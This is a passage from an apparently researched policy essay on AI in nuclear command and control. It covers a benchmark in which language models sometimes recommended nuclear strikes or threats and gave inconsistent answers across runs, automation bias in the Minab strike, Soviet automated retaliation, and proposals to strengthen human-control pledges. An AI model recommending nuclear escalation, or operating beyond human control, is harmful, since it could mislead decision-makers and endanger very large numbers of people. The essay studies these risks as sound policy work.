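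In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found that models chose nuclear use far less often than Payne's models did. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, each with five possible responses ranging from no escalation to a nuclear strike. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The set-up probably explains much of the difference. Payne's models fought long contests that one side had to win, while these models recommended a single step. Neither study's figure is a good estimate of what a model would advise in a real crisis, and developers have since released newer models.

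The benchmark's findings on consistency are more relevant to human checking. The researchers asked each model every question five times, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would see a single answer with a short rationale, and nothing to suggest that the next run might contradict it. Asking several times would expose the inconsistency, but agreement would not prove that the advice was sound. Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts and also chose nuclear use most often.

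Neither study included human players, so neither can show whether a person would have rejected the models' advice. Payne cites a 2024 war game by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Experts might therefore have reason to correct the models' advice, but the comparison doesn't show that they would.

### The strike on Minab

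It can be hard to establish, even after a strike, whether people trusted a machine too much. In a recent conventional case, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, on 28 February 2026. It was the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war on Iran, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026), and killed about 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026). Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system that US forces used in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026).

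The official findings remain secret, and the Pentagon had released nothing by 26 November, according to Newsweek. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN's reporting, says that an investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported the demand from Congress in July. In September Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, cited officials involved in the internal investigation in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026). Press TV has an obvious interest in the story, and its report is no substitute for the official findings.

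Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), which also relays CNN's reporting, makes the most specific allegation. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings in a database that their intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date. If that is right, at least one computer system gave a correct warning and people overrode it, which looks more like the Vincennes case than the Patriot accidents. Automation bias could still have contributed if the same people trusted a target list that software had built from the old data, but outdated intelligence can also lead to deaths without any AI.

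AI could more plausibly have made such a mistake more likely by speeding up targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That leaves far fewer people who might remember that a building had become a school. Minab supports the critics' general point that human approval can fail to stop a strike based on bad information, but it isn't yet evidence that AI caused the failure.

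### How much human vigilance can AI afford to lose?

Even if people become worse at catching errors, the whole system could become safer if AI makes few enough of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that an existing warning system raises 1,000 false alarms over a long period and officers reject 90% of them. The remaining 100 reach the leader as apparent attacks. An AI system then halves the false alarms to 500. If officers now reject 80%, 100 still get through, so the new system is safer if they reject more than that and more dangerous if they reject less. If AI instead cuts the false alarms to 100, no more get through than before, even if officers reject none.

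In general, if false alarms fall by a factor of k, the new system lets fewer through when:

new rejection rate > 1 − k × (1 − old rejection rate)

| Officers' old rejection rate | Break-even rate if AI halves false alarms | Break-even rate if AI cuts them tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% |

The better people are at rejecting false alarms, the smaller the loss of vigilance that would cancel out the benefit of better software. No false alarm has yet led to a nuclear launch, so the lower rows may be closer to reality than the first, though there have been too few serious alarms to distinguish a 99% rejection rate from 99.9%. At 99%, even software that produced a tenth as many false alarms would make things worse if officers began to accept more than one in ten of them.

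The rejection rate could fall even if officers don't become complacent, because AI would probably first remove the crude false alarms that officers catch most easily. In the 90% example, suppose officers would have rejected all 500 alarms that AI removes. The 100 convincing ones remain among the other 500, so equally careful officers now reject 80%, and the leader hears as many false reports as before.

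Complacency could outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Reducing false alarms may therefore also make people less likely to question those that remain. If the number of false alarms halves but officers accept twice the share of them, they accept as many false alarms as before.

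The critics' objection holds if the AI is only modestly better than what it replaces, especially where human checking was already excellent. It no longer holds if the AI cuts false alarms drastically, the improvement lasts into a crisis, and human checking does not decline by as much. Nobody has published the rates needed to tell which case applies to a real warning centre. The calculation is even harder to apply to summaries and lists of options, because there is often no agreed way to count an error.

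Depp and Scharre show how much may depend on details the pledges leave out. If a model detects that a missile is being fuelled, the screen could show "fueling" or "preparing to launch". An analyst who sees "fueling", the more cautious wording, is more likely to look for further evidence. Depp and Scharre also ask whether a human may simply deliver an algorithm's recommendation to the president, or must first understand the data and form an independent judgement. In their June 2026 reassessment, they called the US-Chinese agreement on human control "a valuable first step" but said much work remained.

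Whether a human catches the machine's mistakes matters most when time is short. Shanahan points out that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some nuclear crises but only minutes under launch on warning. A president who has days can send analysts back to the raw data or wait for another satellite pass. When there are only minutes, the president can do little more than ask whether the officers are sure, and officers in positions like Petrov's have to do almost all the checking before anyone calls the president.

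## What do defenders reply, and what could be added to the pledges?

Defenders of the pledges don't deny that software can mislead a leader, but they reply that governments might really automate a launch, that the existing promises are broader or more useful than critics admit, and that wider limits would have serious drawbacks or be impossible to check. Some of these arguments come from people who also think the pledges are too weak.

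### The temptation to automate

The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear retaliation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a Cold War system meant to guarantee a counterstrike even if a US attack killed the Soviet leadership. Once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found that the communications link to the leadership no longer worked, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

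Perimeter left the last step to a person, so a modern version might comply with the Lima sentence. But the official in the bunker would have known little beyond what the system had inferred from its sensors and a silent communications link.

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, because hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave less time to react to a first strike. Herbert Lin wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody had seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision, so he presumably gives their proposal little weight.

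A government might also automate its weapons to make a threat more believable. Two nuclear-armed states in a crisis are a little like two drivers heading straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Thomas Schelling, a theorist of nuclear strategy, observed that a driver could win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car, because only the other driver could then prevent the crash. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that an automated launch system could have the same effect, and that an aggressor might use one to keep other states from defending its victim.

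Their evidence comes from three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version, people would carry out the threat, while in the other, AI would launch a weapon automatically when Russia's early-warning system detected the NATO attack. The table shows what changed when the threat was automatic.

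| Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO acted | Support for defying the threat | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower (20% strongly opposed defiance, against 11%) | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

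The 2026 article describes the automated threats as more credible and more effective, which simplifies these results. The members of parliament (MPs), whose views matter most for policy, did not find the automated threats more credible, but were still less willing to defy them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

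The participants also read that British and US intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove its system was on, because it could secretly switch the software off or add a human override. A rival who suspected a bluff would have less reason to give way, which makes automation less tempting than the experiments suggest.

Critics can accept all this and still say that the pledges address the less likely danger. The promises of France, the United Kingdom and the United States also do not bind Russia, the aggressor in the experiments. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), presents the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces as a supporter of human decisions on nuclear use. But the reason he gave in December 2024 was that replacing a human was "currently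 impractical", and better technology could change that.

### The red line and the first step

The US State Department has defended the 2022 commitment. In *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*, Bell (2024), then the department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear affairs, quoted the wording on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions and called it essential to draw "this clear red line" on AI and automation. Bell also said that such commitments could reassure other governments about how states adopt new technology. A simple rule is useful here because officials in a rival capital can understand it without knowing anything about the software.

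The paper containing the commitment also arguably restrains AI well before the launch order, because it promises leaders enough time to decide. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) think the commitment and this promise together imply some self-restraint in adopting AI, as well as backup measures against accidental use.

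Lin counters by imagining a chain of command with no people between the sensors and the national leader, who receives only a high-confidence recommendation. He argues that this would technically satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop or in political control. He is right about the British promise of political control and the Lima sentence. The 2022 paper would at least require an officer in the chain to approve each output, though the leader would be hardly any better informed. The red line clearly covers the launch order, but how it applies to the steps before that is unclear.

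The formula also has critics on the disarmament side. According to Su and colleagues, officials from states without nuclear weapons worried that stressing human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Their doubts led the United States to drop the formula from its 2023 Political Declaration.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made a more modest case for the Lima sentence. "You need to start somewhere," he told reporters at a White House briefing after the meeting. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he saw a long-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. On this view, the sentence mattered mainly because China agreed to it, two months after declining the Seoul text.

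The Lima agreement would be worth more if another step followed, but Sullivan was careful not to predict one. He also had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward. The record before Lima was discouraging. Bell had said that July that the five nuclear-weapon states had not reached consensus on Sullivan's 2023 proposals, which included crisis communication channels, notification of missile launches and a human in the loop for NC3.

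Su and colleagues suggest that the human-control principle has gone further than the rest because it lowers the risk of accidental use without asking states to fundamentally change their weapons, strategies or behaviour. That makes it easy to accept but also limits what it can achieve. The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 is the nearest thing to a second step so far, and it is just as vague about the human's role.

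### What excluding AI would cost

Defenders of AI in warning and intelligence can point to cases where people have almost no time to assess a threat. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Officers can't compare many sources in that time, but software might at least rule out some possibilities. Su and colleagues see the episode as a strong incentive for Pakistan to use more AI. Bell argued that responsibly developed AI could give decision-makers high-quality information.

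Some uses of AI would strengthen human control directly. The US military continuously evaluates the people who work with its nuclear weapons, looking for warning signs such as financial trouble or drug misuse. Lin suggests that AI could search for these signs and flag concerns for a human to review. It could also help guard access to weapons by recognising authorised staff, for example from the way they walk. A ban on all AI in nuclear forces would rule out both uses.

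But better pattern recognition does not prevent every false alarm. In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live US warning computer, which indicated an attack. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have made the same mistake, because a realistic tape contains the readings of a real attack. The solution was to look beyond the sensors. The Pakistani example can also support the opposite argument, because if only software can assess a missile in 30 seconds, the person who approves its answer provides little check.

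Instead of a general ban, Lin proposes judging each use separately. AI is less risky when mistakes have small consequences, people have time to review the output, and they can compare it with a known right answer. Predictive maintenance meets these conditions well, while early warning meets them poorly because the stakes are enormous, time is short and nobody can be certain whether an attack is real until the missiles land or fail to arrive. The benefits lost by excluding AI are therefore a good argument against a total ban, but a much weaker one against strict limits in a warning centre.

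### Limits that nobody can inspect

Lin also makes the defenders' best argument against wider international limits, though he believes the present pledges "do not go far enough". Cold War arms control was possible because satellites could see missile silos and submarines under construction, but they can't see what a computer is doing. An inspector would need to examine the code actually running on it, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose.

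Limits on AI's influence are even harder to verify. To check whether humans had controlled the information behind a decision, inspectors would need to know how much an AI output had affected each stage of it. Su and colleagues conclude that the necessary access to nuclear systems is practically impossible, even between cooperative states. A government that allowed it would show outsiders how to deceive or disable its NC3.

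The argument about verification is weaker than it seems, because the existing pledges are just as hard to verify and their defenders still consider them worth having. It also matters little for limits that benefit the state adopting them. A government has good reason to keep an unreliable model out of its own warning centre whatever its rivals do, because it would be the one to act on a false alarm. Verification is a serious obstacle to limits that mainly benefit a rival. A government has much less reason to stop using AI to track a rival's submarines, for example, since the rival would gain most of the safety.

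### The vote on resolution 80/23

The nuclear-armed states had a chance to go further in December 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems. It urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish policies putting this principle into practice, and to rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asked them to share information about these measures voluntarily, without compromising national security. The resolution is not legally binding and does not ban AI from NC3.

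The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) after the earlier vote in the Assembly's First Committee. They complained that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, then repeated their 2022 commitment almost word for word. The complaint has some basis, because the Assembly mentioned AI's benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but not for early warning or for informing leaders. Still, a paragraph on those benefits would not have changed what the Assembly was asking the three governments to do.

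The United States may have had a broader objection. At the same session it voted against a separate resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the US delegation opposed that resolution because it feared a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The same fear could have influenced its vote on the nuclear resolution.

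According to RSIS, Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan objected that the resolution overlooked risks outside NC3, which is close to the critics' complaint about the pledges. It also objected that the resolution overlooked differences in how states manage their systems and disclose information about them.

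None of these votes shows that a government plans to break its promise, and the three allies could still publish detailed policies of their own. But difficulty verifying compliance can't explain their opposition, because the resolution provided for no inspections. It asked states to explain how they keep humans in control, a natural next step after promising to do so. Through the resolution, the Assembly also put the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026, so states could at least discuss it further then.

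### What could be added

Governments could take most of the steps that would make the pledges more useful without waiting for a treaty.

| Addition | Main risk it would reduce | Could a state adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous nuclear weapons | Launch without a human order | Yes, but a joint ban would do more |
| Limits on the degree and type of AI in each system | False alarms and misleading summaries | Yes, for its own systems |
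| Separation of warning software from launch authority | A false alarm that leads directly towards launch | Yes |
| No AI selection of nuclear targets | Flawed strike options | Yes |
| Fail-safe reviews that cover AI | Hidden faults, hacking and corrupted data | Yes |
| Longer decision time | A launch before anyone has checked the warning | Yes, at a military cost |
| US–China talks | Misread attacks and fears for second-strike forces | No |

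The proposed ban on autonomous nuclear weapons is closest to the existing pledges. Su and colleagues would extend it to vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that a state could not evade the ban by relabeling a vehicle. They believe no autonomous nuclear weapon is in operation yet, though Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Members of the US Congress introduced a bill in 2023 to deny funds for using an autonomous system to launch a nuclear weapon.

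Limits on the degree and type of AI would address the critics' concerns more directly. Su and colleagues suggest two levels of rules, with a general commitment by all nuclear-armed states to human control and technical red lines for the systems where AI causes most concern. They leave the red lines for governments to work out. One could bar any model from merging satellite and radar data until an officer has seen each separately. Petrov benefited from that kind of separate check when ground radars failed to confirm the satellite alarm. States could revise the red lines as the technology changed without reopening the general commitment.

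Separating warning from launch authority would rule out a successor to Perimeter, in which sensor readings and a lost communications link could change who was able to order a launch. Under a strict version, no output from warning software could transfer that authority or make weapons readier to fire. The rule would not stop a leader who believed a false alarm from personally ordering a launch. Lin recommends a different kind of separation, in which people and equipment can keep working competently if the AI fails. For a warning centre, that would presumably mean practising regularly with the software switched off.

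A complete ban on AI in nuclear target selection may be broader than necessary. Lin considers AI less risky when planners choose targets in advance and have time to examine its suggestions, and more dangerous when it chooses targets in real time. A narrower rule could forbid real-time selection by AI but let software calculate a cruise missile's route to a target that people had picked. Neither rule would stop an AI summary from leaving out the option of waiting.

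Fail-safe reviews avoid the problem of secrecy because a government can give its own reviewers access that it would never give a foreign inspector. Bell's example of a step that a state can take by itself was an independent review, ordered by Congress, of whether US nuclear weapons and their supporting systems were safe, secure and reliable. Su and colleagues want such reviews to examine technical failures in AI models and threats to information security. But outsiders may never learn whether a government fixed the faults its reviewers found.

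More decision time would help against any false alarm, whether or not AI was involved. Lin notes that a state could reduce the danger by giving up silo-based missiles, which it might feel compelled to launch before an attack destroyed them, though he does not say whether it should. Giving them up would make the state more dependent on its submarines just when governments fear that AI could make submarines easier to find. States also seem to be moving the other way, since Su and colleagues find them holding more firmly to launch on warning. For neighbours such as India and Pakistan, geography limits how much time any reform could add.

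The United States and China would have to act together on the risks that arise between them. Chinese and US experts have identified several, including spying on NC3 networks, cyberattacks on systems with both military and civilian uses, and attempts by a third party to provoke a war. Official talks could start with these risks, perhaps in the Super Intelligence Dialogue that the two presidents agreed to open.

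They could also agree on rules for behaviour instead of software. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1972 with an agreement on how their ships and aircraft should act when they met at sea. Su and colleagues suggest a similar approach to military activities that use AI, including operations near missile submarines. If an underwater drone had to keep a certain distance from another country's submarine, for example, the submarine's crew could measure the distance without seeing the drone's code.
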